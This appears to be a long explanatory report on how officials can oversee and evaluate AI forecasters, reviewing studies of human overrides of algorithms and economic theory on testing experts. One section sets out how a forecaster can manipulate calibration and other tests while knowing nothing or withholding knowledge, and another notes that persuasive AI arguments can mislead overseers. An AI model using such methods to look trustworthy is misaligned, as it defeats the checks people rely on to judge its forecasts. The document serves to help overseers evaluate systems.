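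Even so, letting her overrule the algorithms would barely improve the hospital's diagnoses. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients were sick. She said "no" to 35 of them, of whom 18 were healthy and 17 were sick, so replacing the algorithms' "yes" with her answer would have produced 107 correct diagnoses instead of 106. For the other two radiologists, the figures are 107 and 97. Her opinion is more useful for adjusting a probability. Giving every patient the average risk of 72% would produce a Brier score of 0.203. Using 49% when she said "no" and 79% when she said "yes" improves it to 0.187, though these percentages come from the same patients and would probably do a little worse on new ones.

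The finding itself also warrants caution. The study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, which may favour radiologists over algorithms. The algorithms answered only yes or no, and a system that gave probabilities might have separated some of the 148 patients by itself.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so they had no private cue in the usual sense. They must have got information from the image that the algorithms missed. The condition depends on whether the forecast reflects the person's evidence, and a forecast can fail to reflect a fact even when the system has read it.

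*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether people know things that are missing from the data. The researchers studied 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding, for whom hospitals use a risk score based on nine measurements. The score leaves out, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking. The researchers paired patients with identical measurements and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine measurements, the swaps should have made them more accurate as often as less accurate. Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have made the doctors less accurate in 42 and more accurate in 2, a difference that is extremely unlikely to be chance.

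The doctors still did no better than the score. They made the right decision for 55% of patients and admitted 99% of those who turned out to need it. If they had admitted every patient with a score above 1 and no one else, they would have been right for 60% of patients and admitted 98% of those who needed it.

A person's real information can also improve a forecast very little on average. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tested on the same patients how much the doctors' decisions would improve a prediction. On 724 held-out patients, the squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. Relying on the doctors only where they were most informative looked more promising. A rule that followed the doctors in one of seven risk groups, and made a single decision for everyone in each of the others,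 cut unnecessary admissions from 77% to 54% of the patients who didn't need to be admitted. But it also failed to admit 2.6% of those who did, more than clinical guidelines allow.

None of these experiments involved a modern AI forecaster. It is easy to add useful information to a nine-item score, but it should be much harder to add any to a system that can search the news in dozens of languages. The studies show that a less accurate person can have something useful to add, but the official would need her own track record to know whether she does.

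She could record which forecasts she would change, and in which direction, before the questions resolve. A strong cue shows up quickly. If she flags five independent 80% forecasts as too high and four of the events don't happen, there is less than a 1% chance that a calibrated system would have done that badly by luck. With a weaker cue, where the events she flags happen 70% of the time instead of 80%, she would need about 140 of them for a good chance of detecting the difference. She also has to decide on the cue in advance. The 2,893 patients in the main sample of the 2024 study fell into 669 groups with identical measurements, and anyone who searches that many groups for patterns will find some by chance.

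### What happens as the system reads more

People's advantage in such studies often comes from information the algorithm was not given. Alur and colleagues also looked at an experiment in which people and algorithms judged whether a team had solved an escape-room puzzle. The people saw a photograph of the team, while the algorithms had only 33 facts about the photograph, such as the number of people in it. A model that the researchers built was right 72% of the time and the best-performing group of people 67%, but the people's guesses still added information. They might have added less if the model could have looked at the photographs.

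If the system gets all the information in the overseer's cue and uses it properly, her evidence can no longer improve its forecasts. In the thousand-case example, the system's score would improve from 0.160 to 0.139 and hers would stay at 0.236.

Her opinion can even do harm at that point if someone counts it as independent evidence. Suppose the system's forecast is 80% and she says "yes", as she does in 70% of the cases where such events happen and 30% of those where they don't. Multiplying the odds as if her evidence were separate gives 4 × 7/3, or about 90%. If she is only repeating information the system has already used, the right answer is still 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this way of combining forecasts goes wrong when the model already makes the best possible use of information that the person shares. In their test on nearly 29,000 image labels from 145 people, the best-calibrated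 version of the model never produced the best combined forecasts. It did when they simulated people who knew only a patient's age, sex and the position of a skin lesion, while the model had only the picture. The overlap between a person's errors and the system's also matters when an overseer decides how much weight to give her own opinion.

Some of what the official knows will probably stay private for a long time, because the system has no access to a confidential phone call or a remark at dinner unless someone writes it down. She also has to flag the cases where she is the better judge, since, as Nalisnick and colleagues show, a program without access to her private information can't reliably identify them. It can at best use her average accuracy across cases it can't tell apart.

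But her overrides can start to make the forecasts worse before the system has learned everything she knows. Suppose she notices the first cue in 80% of the cases where it is present and imagines it in 5% of those where it is absent. Her rate of correct flags is 16 times her rate of false ones, above the 11 she needs, so changing the system's 80% forecasts to 20% makes them more accurate. Then the system gains access to a source that reveals half of the cue cases, and it lowers its forecasts for those to 20%. Its remaining high forecasts, now recalibrated to 83%, contain only 25 cue cases among 475. The ratio she needs rises to 20, so the same overrides now make the forecasts worse, even though she reads the cue as well as before.

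## Do people override AI forecasts in the right cases?

People usually don't override AI forecasts in the right cases. In most studies where an algorithm was more accurate than its users, the users would have done better to always follow it than to choose when to overrule it. A minority do improve on the algorithm. In the most detailed field study, which followed judges setting bail, one judge in ten did.

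Most of this research is about classification, such as judging whether a mole is cancerous, where the answer already exists. Fewer studies are about forecasts of future events, and most of those used algorithms far simpler than today's best AI forecasters.

### How much weight people give to advice

Meehl's formulas could beat trained clinicians, but a formula helps only if people follow it. Researchers often measure how far they do with the weight of advice:

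weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the official moves from 30% to 48% after seeing the system's 90%, she has moved 18 of the 60 points between her forecast and the system's, so she has given the system a weight of 0.3. A weight of 1 would mean copying the system, and 0 would mean ignoring it.

In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person, contrary to the long-held view that people distrust algorithms. But they also note that people give too little weight to advice in general, which can make their forecasts less accurate. If the system's forecast is 90% and the official moves only to 48%, her expected Brier score rises by (0.90 − 0.48)², or about 0.18, assuming the system is calibrated and has already used everything she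 knows.

People also tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because 90% forecasts should fail about one time in ten, and an official who treats each failure as a mistake will lose trust in a system that is working properly.

### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well people performed with the AI. Because the experiments used different measures, the paper expressed the differences in standard deviations. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse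 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI was more accurate alone. When the people were more accurate, the combination beat both, outperforming the people alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.74 better than the people alone and 0.54 worse than the AI. Very roughly, people advised by a more accurate AI closed a little over half of the gap between themselves and the AI.

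One of the experiments gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so people and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the official's worse record on trade questions means she is also more likely to override the wrong forecasts. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't vary people's skill while holding everything else constant.

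Results also vary widely around the average, which may depend on when the experiments took place. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the shortfall again in *AutoAnalysis*, an update with newer studies. They used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and on these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52 worse). The agents may have missed studies or misread some numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

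### Telling good advice from bad

These averages don't show whether people followed the AI too rarely, or often enough but in the wrong cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) separated these two mistakes in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, examining colonoscopy videos, and spotting deepfakes and false headlines. Only one dataset, on whether offenders would be rearrested, involved forecasting.

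The researchers compared two procedures. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. In the other, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this second procedure by pairing up judgements that people had already made without the AI, so nobody worked through it themselves.

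The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Its pooled advantage was 4.45 points, and its advantage on rearrests was 5.8 points.

The difference comes from how the two procedures handle disagreements. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 340, and was right in about 210 of those and wrong in about 130. In these disagreements, people who saw the AI's advice switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

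| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (210 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (130 cases) | Total correct out of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI's answer | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Second person, without seeing it | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Always the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Always the first person's original answer | 0 | 130 | 130 |

In the first row, people rejected most of the good advice as well as most of the bad, so their rejection of bad advice doesn't show good judgement. They overruled the AI in about 243 of the 340 disagreements, and it was wrong in only 104 of those, or 43%, which is less than the half they needed to break even.

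Berger and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general tendency to accept or reject it. The ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is how often people take correct advice, the false alarm rate is how often they take incorrect advice, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. With rates of 34% and 20%, d′ is about 0.43. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would score 0, and someone who accepted 84% of the good advice and 16% of the bad would score 2. People therefore had some ability to recognise bad advice, but not much, and they were too reluctant to change their minds.

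The table also shows that, on these averages, the tree is no more accurate than always following the AI. The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If their errors are independent and each person is right with probability p, the odds that two who agree are right, before considering the AI's answer, are p²/(1 − p)². If the AI is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1, so each person must be right more than 75% of the time for overruling it to improve accuracy. An official who is right 70% of the time would get about 87 out of 100 questions right by using the tree with an equally good colleague, and 90 by always following the AI.

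The tree's requirement is harder to meet with real people because their errors aren't independent. When the AI was wrong in these datasets, the second person often made the same mistake. The tree also requires a second person in 20–49% of cases. It is most useful where a human has to make the decision anyway, or where the AI is no better than the people.

### Knowing how good you are

A person has to know how often she is right to decide whether to keep her own answer. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024). They asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and state the probability that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's probability. These 493 knew that the AI was calibrated, and that it was better than the average person but worse than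 the best.

Caplin and colleagues measured each participant's ability and calibration on the photographs that participants judged without AI help. Ability was the share of people in the photographs whom the participant put on the correct side of age 21. Calibration was how closely that share matched the participant's average confidence. Someone who is right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 65% is therefore better calibrated than someone who is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 95%.

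The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its answers raised people's average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%, but 68% of those who saw them would have been more accurate if they had copied every one. Some of the other 32% probably matched or beat the AI by luck, since each person judged only 80 photographs with its help.

About 80% of participants were overconfident, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Overconfident participants lost the most on photographs where the AI was right, because they kept their own wrong answers, while those with less confidence lost the most where the AI was wrong.

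Better calibration made no detectable difference to people working without the AI. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points when working with the AI. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. People who were good at judging ages but didn't know how good they were gained the least.

So a person can make good use of a more accurate adviser if she knows she is less accurate. The official could find out how accurate she is by scoring her own forecasts. She might also practise, since Caplin and colleagues cite evidence that training can improve calibration, sometimes in under an hour. But the participants had only the photographs that the AI was given, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have information the AI lacks.

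### One judge in ten

Judges who set bail have information that the algorithm lacks, and they forecast whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, then converts the total into a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6. The judge also sees a report with information the algorithm doesn't use, such as signs of mental illness or whether the defendant is homeless. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

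A judge may override a forecast because she disagrees about the risk, or because she agrees but is more willing to release people. To distinguish these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated safest. If the judge only wanted a different release rate, the defendants she released would have the same rate of misconduct as those the algorithm released. If she was better than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants, hers would have a lower rate.

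The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers can estimate this because the court assigns cases more or less at random among the judges on duty. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of cases and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 16% if a judge released all of them.

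On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar for missed court dates alone and for new arrests alone, so they don't seem to depend on which kind of misconduct a judge cared about most.

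The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a supervisor couldn't have identified them from override rates alone. They also did so at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. The two groups had similar ages, politics and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

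The more successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more importance on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the other judges put more on demographic facts such as race. Court records show that the less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the report that did predict misconduct.

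The less successful judges also overreacted to recent events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that after a defendant came before them who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. This had no detectable effect on the rate of misconduct among those they released. The successful judges didn't react this way. An official who has just lived through a surprise ban on rice exports may likewise start raising every forecast of a ban, though the rice ban has almost no bearing on most of them.

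The one-in-ten figure is specific to these judges and to a simple points system, which leaves out more information than an AI forecaster that searches the news would.

People may accept a recommendation without believing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. One likely reason is that the judge would take less blame if the defendant went on to offend. The official has the same incentive to defer. If the system forecasts a ban that never comes, she can defend having followed it by pointing to its record, but if she overrides it and the ban comes, she alone is to blame. She could therefore act on the forecast even when she has good evidence that it is wrong.

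### Managers, radiologists and planners

Hiring managers also did worse when they went against an algorithm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, but managers could still hire anyone. The main outcome was how long new workers stayed.

NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* found that relying on the test raised new hires' average length of stay by about 15%. A manager made an exception if, for example, she hired an applicant from the middle-scoring group over one from the high-scoring group. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable in interviews, those who made more of them should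 have hired people who stayed at least as long. The comparison is between managers' averages, so some individual exceptions may still have been good.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) got a different result with radiologists. They randomly offered the radiologists an AI's predictions and asked for the probability that a chest X-ray showed each of several diseases. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. According to Caplin and colleagues, the radiologists used the AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgement. Angelova and colleagues add that accuracy did not improve on average unless the radiologists also received information about the patient's background.

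Evidence from real business forecasts is more favourable to human judgement. Companies often use software to forecast sales and let planners adjust the numbers. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues examined more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made the forecasts worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

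For a given piece of evidence, a small change to a forecast is safer than a large one. Large changes can still do better on average, because a planner who makes one probably knows something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled an order. Many small changes may reflect only a feeling that the number looks a bit low. An official who wants to move a forecast from 90% to 85% should ask what she knows that makes 85% the better number.

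The software in these companies worked mostly from past sales, so planners could easily have information it lacked. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that people tend to outperform quantitative forecasts when data are sparse, and that they can use context missing from a model's dataset. AI systems that read the news have reduced this advantage.

### People forecasting world events

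The official's situation most closely resembles an American government competition that began in 2017. Hundreds of volunteers forecast things such as the number of large earthquakes in a month or the price of gold on a given date. Some of them saw a statistical model's forecast and could choose whether to use it.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) used data from one of the competing teams to estimate how much people trusted the models. People used the models less than the researchers expected and readily dismissed forecasts that contradicted what they already believed, according to an account from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked. The researchers had thought many people would rely on the models too heavily. The better forecasters could tell when to trust the model and when to trust their own research,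 but the average forecaster couldn't.

Access to the models still improved accuracy, and people and models together beat either alone. That fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, because these models were not better than the human forecasters, though some of the team had expected them to be. Today's best AI systems are about as accurate as superforecasters, so they are more accurate than most people. In that situation, a person and an AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

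People tend to dismiss forecasts they disagree with, which is especially harmful here because the system can improve the official's decision only when it disagrees with her. If her forecast and the system's both give a ban about an 80% chance, it hardly matters which one she uses.

### Does it help to show the AI's confidence?

In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well they chose. The way people read the numbers may be part of the reason.

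Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes an experiment in which people answered either-or questions, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. The questions included which period a painting came from and whether a passage was sarcastic. About half of the participants saw exaggerated confidence, such as 80% when the AI's actual confidence was 70%. Their decisions were more accurate, by about 2% to 6% depending on the task.

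Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because people tended to ignore advice given with 60–70% confidence and to take notice at 80–90%. The AI was usually better than they were, so they did better when they followed it more often. The exaggeration didn't make them better at spotting the AI's errors, and it sometimes led them to abandon correct answers.

For someone who already follows the system, exaggeration only does harm. Suppose the official should buy wheat if a ban is more than 75% likely, and the system's real estimate is 70%. If it displays 80%, she buys when she shouldn't. If she knew about the exaggeration, she could correct for it, but then it would no longer persuade her to give the system more weight.

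An AI that understates its confidence may also help by teaching people to be less sure of themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint from November, describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with feedback, then saw the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then judged new images without help.

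One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were calibrated and therefore often close to 0 or 100%. A third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers. All three groups became about 3 percentage points more accurate, but only the first became better calibrated. Its miscalibration, measured by the component of the Brier score that Murphy defined, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

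At the start, nearly half of the participants' answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, though they were right only about 70% of the time. Watching a cautious AI taught them to give less extreme answers, but there was little sign that they had learned which cells were hard to judge.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Exaggerated confidence made people follow a better adviser while they had access to it, and understated confidence made them more modest after the adviser was removed. Both experiments used classification tasks, and neither tested whether people became better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

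### Explanations and convincing reasons

Like confidence levels, explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, even though a person could check the AI's reasons against what she knows. The 2026 update found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This comparison can't show whether explanations helped people identify the AI's errors or just persuaded them to follow it more often. The studies with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

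Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed included explanations of the AI's advice, with 1,423 people making about 50,000 decisions in 16 experimental conditions. The hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody sees an explanation, was still more accurate in 11 of those conditions. Expert dermatologists did no better when the advice was explained. Across the datasets, explanations did not consistently help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

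The study of fake hotel reviews suggests why explanations can help anyway. The AI judged 87% of the reviews correctly, while people alone judged 51% correctly, no better than chance. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 6.7 points below the tree. Those who also saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced the AI scored 4 points above the tree.

Another group saw the verdict with a random heatmap, which contained no information about the AI's reasons. They scored about the same as the tree, so the heatmap seems to have raised their score by about 7 points. It probably made the AI look more credible, so people followed it more often, since it couldn't have helped them find the AI's errors. If the AI had been worse than a coin flip, the random heatmap would presumably have made people less accurate. People who saw no explanation but learned how accurate the AI was scored highest,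 6 points above the tree.

This is a problem for an overseer who plans to defer whenever the system gives a good argument. How much an argument should raise her trust depends on how much more often the system produces such arguments for good forecasts than for bad ones. Suppose she thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the system's 90% is better than her 30%. If it can write an argument that she finds convincing for 95% of its good forecasts and 90% of its bad ones, reading one should move the odds only to

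3 × 0.95/0.90 = 3.2 to 1.

If it could do so for only 30% of its bad forecasts, the odds would rise to 9.5 to 1. The more persuasive a system is in general, the closer these two percentages become and the less an overseer can learn from its arguments about whether the forecast is good. A skilled writer can make a case for either answer, so a convincing argument may be better evidence of the writer's skill than of what will happen to wheat.

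An argument can still be useful if it contains a claim she can check, such as that the neighbour's harvest fell by a fifth. If she finds that the harvest rose, she has evidence against the forecast that doesn't depend on how well the system writes. But even if the claims are true, she doesn't know what the system left out unless someone else, perhaps a rival AI system, has a reason to tell her.

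## Can a forecaster pass the tests and still mislead?

If the official can learn little from a persuasive argument, she can turn to the system's record, which doesn't depend on how well the system writes. But a forecaster can also manipulate its record. Economists have shown that a forecaster who knows nothing can be sure of looking calibrated, and that one who knows a great deal can look calibrated while withholding much of that knowledge.

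### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can still make forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Their paper took seven years to be published. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journals rejected it without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple way to do it. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each. The tally is the number of rainy days that followed the forecast, minus the number there should have been. If he has said 30% on 40 days, it should have rained on 12 of them. If it rained on 15, the tally is +3. If he has said 40% on 50 days and it rained on 14 of them instead of 20, that tally is −6. Each morning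 he does the following:

1. If some forecast has a tally of zero, he uses it.
2. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive tally and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive.
3. He picks one of the two at random, giving more weight to the one whose tally is closer to zero. With tallies of +3 and −6, he says 30% with probability 2/3 and 40% with probability 1/3.

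To see why this works, write G for the tally of the forecast he uses, c for the forecast and a for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The day changes the tally by a − c, and so changes its square by about 2G(a − c). If it rains, the average value of G(a − c) is

2/3 × 3 × 0.7 − 1/3 × 6 × 0.6 = 0.2,

and if it stays dry, the average is

−2/3 × 3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 6 × 0.4 = 0.2.

If he had simply said 30% and it had rained, the figure would have been 2.1. By randomising, he ensures that a day that worsens one tally would have improved the other, so the two effects nearly cancel. The remaining 0.2 comes from the gap between 30% and 40%, and it shrinks if he uses forecasts that are closer together. The tallies therefore stay small compared with the number of days, which is all that calibration requires.

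Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster only corrects his past record and never uses evidence about the coming weather. He has to randomise, because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict his next forecast could make it rain exactly when that forecast was below 50%, which would leave him badly miscalibrated. Randomising protects him as long as the opponent must choose the weather before the forecast is drawn. Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can achieve a slightly weaker kind of calibration, which pools neighbouring forecasts, without randomising, even when the opponent sees the forecast first.

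Hart proves that some strategy guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days. That means an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and at most 5 points after 8,000 days.

So calibration alone is no evidence that a forecaster knows anything.

### Which other tests can an ignorant forecaster pass?

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. In the usual story, Bob claims to be an expert and Alice tests him. He announces a probability each period, they see what happens, and after a fixed number of periods she passes or fails him. Alice wants to be fair to real experts, so she chooses a test that anyone who reports the true probabilities has, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni showed that even if Bob knows nothing about the true probabilities, he can make his chance of passing as close to 95% as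 he likes, whatever happens.

The proof treats the test as a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew how nature would choose the outcomes, he could report the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time, so he has a good reply to each of nature's strategies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, he must also have a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart points out that it is usually a fallacy to go from a reply for each strategy to one reply for all, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because the game is finite and both players can randomise.

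Sandroni's theorem assumes that Bob knows the test in advance. It also assumes that Alice judges him only on the forecasts he actually made, not on what he would have forecast if events had gone differently, and that she insists on a test that passes the truth whatever the truth is. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that drawing the test at random from a list Bob knows doesn't reliably help Alice, because he can still find a strategy that is unlikely to fail. But no strategy beats every such test at once, so Bob may fail a test he can't anticipate.

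For the official, the last assumption matters most. A rule such as "pass anyone with a Brier score below 0.17" violates it, because someone who correctly gave each side of a fair coin a 50% chance would score 0.25 and fail. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an ignorant forecaster can get 0.17, and nobody could expect to get that score on coin tosses. Unlike good calibration, a good Brier score on questions that are hard to predict is evidence of knowledge. A poor score is harder to interpret, since the forecaster may be ignorant or the events may be unpredictable.

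The theorem also shows only that a winning strategy exists. Finding it may take more computing power than anyone has, and Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to beat. Calibration tests lack this protection because the recipe above needs only a notebook and a die.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test requires much more from Bob. He must hand over a complete theory at the start, including his forecast after every possible run of outcomes. Alice fixes a list of sequences of outcomes. Around each one, she marks out a group of similar sequences, making the groups small enough that they are very unlikely under Bob's theory. She repeats this with smaller and smaller groups, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence keeps falling into them.

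A forecaster who submits the true theory will pass the test with probability one. No matter how an ignorant Bob randomises, he is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes. This does not show that he is likely to fail, and Olszewski and Sandroni say they do not claim it does. The basic test also needs an infinite run of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a version that can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, with no limit set in advance on how many.

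Alice can also try to narrow down how the outcomes arise. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, suppose she knows that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin of unknown bias. Alice can learn the bias from an infinite run of tosses, and she can learn from Bob's forecasts what he believed about the bias at the start. She can then test that belief against the bias, and an ignorant Bob can't be sure of passing.

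An ignorant Bob can pass again unless Alice has both the infinite data and the restriction. This is odd, because a large enough finite number of tosses would let Alice estimate the coin's bias as accurately as she liked. The result is of little direct use to the official, because export bans are not tosses of one coin and she has a few hundred resolved questions at best.

### Comparing two forecasters

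The official only needs to know whether the system forecasts better than she does, or better than a rival system, not whether it has the true probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing the probabilities each forecaster had given to the events that occurred. They showed, according to Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On comparison of expert* (2017), that if one forecaster knows the true process and the other is ignorant, either the test picks the informed forecaster or the ignorant one's forecasts are close to the informed one's. In the second case, choosing the ignorant forecaster does little harm.

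Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn the comparison into a share of confidence for each forecaster. In their example, one forecaster gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and another gives it 10%. If ten tosses produce five heads, the first forecaster's probability for that sequence is (0.6 × 0.4)⁵ and the second's is (0.1 × 0.9)⁵. The ratio is about 135 to 1, so the first forecaster gets over 99% of the confidence, although both are wrong. A comparison shows which forecaster is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is.

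The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that theirs is essentially the only test that treats the two forecasters alike and meets two modest conditions. A forecaster who is right shouldn't expect the test to strongly favor the other, and a forecaster who gave what happened a relatively high probability must have some chance of coming out ahead. If the two forecasters keep disagreeing by enough, the test identifies an informed one within a fixed number of periods, though no test can do so in every case.

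Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart suggested grouping questions by the forecasts of two forecasters at once. Take all the questions on which the AI system forecast 90% and a rival forecast 60%. If the system's forecasts match the true chances, 90% of these events will happen, whatever the rival forecast. If only 75% happen, the rival knows something that the system's forecasts don't reflect. The official can use the same check to find out whether the system's forecast screens off her own evidence. A forecaster who knows the true process always passes it in the long run.

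These methods work much less well when no forecaster in the comparison is informed. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, cite Olszewski and Sandroni's result that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, even with unlimited data. An official who compares two AI systems should therefore include a simple benchmark, such as the historical rate of export bans, and check that at least one system clearly beats it.

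### Contracts that only an informed forecaster would accept

Alice could also offer Bob a bet and see whether he takes it. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that works even with a single question. It pays Bob the amount by which his Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. If he knows that the chance of an event is 90% and the rival says 30%, he expects to gain (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, plus the bonus. He can't expect to lose money, whatever the rival says. If Bob doesn't know the chance, the rival might, and Bob would then expect to lose money.

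However, it deters an ignorant Bob only if he judges every offer by its worst case. An ignorant but optimistic Bob would sign. Two ignorant forecasters could also agree to give the same number and both collect the bonus.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) instead treat an expert as someone who can find things out. If experts can't learn more than they already know, any contract that all of them would accept is also acceptable to every charlatan, whatever he believes. When they can learn, a simple contract can separate some experts from charlatans. Bob receives a fee, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs.

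Their illustration is a treatment whose chance of success is either 75% or 25%, where an expert can run a pilot study that points to the right figure 75% of the time. Let the fee be 35,000, the penalty 80,000 and the cost of the study 2,000. A charlatan who considers the two figures equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose 5,000 and refuses. An expert with the same opinion can run the study first. That cuts her chance of paying to 37.5%, and she expects to gain

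35,000 − 0.375 × 80,000 − 2,000 = 3,000.

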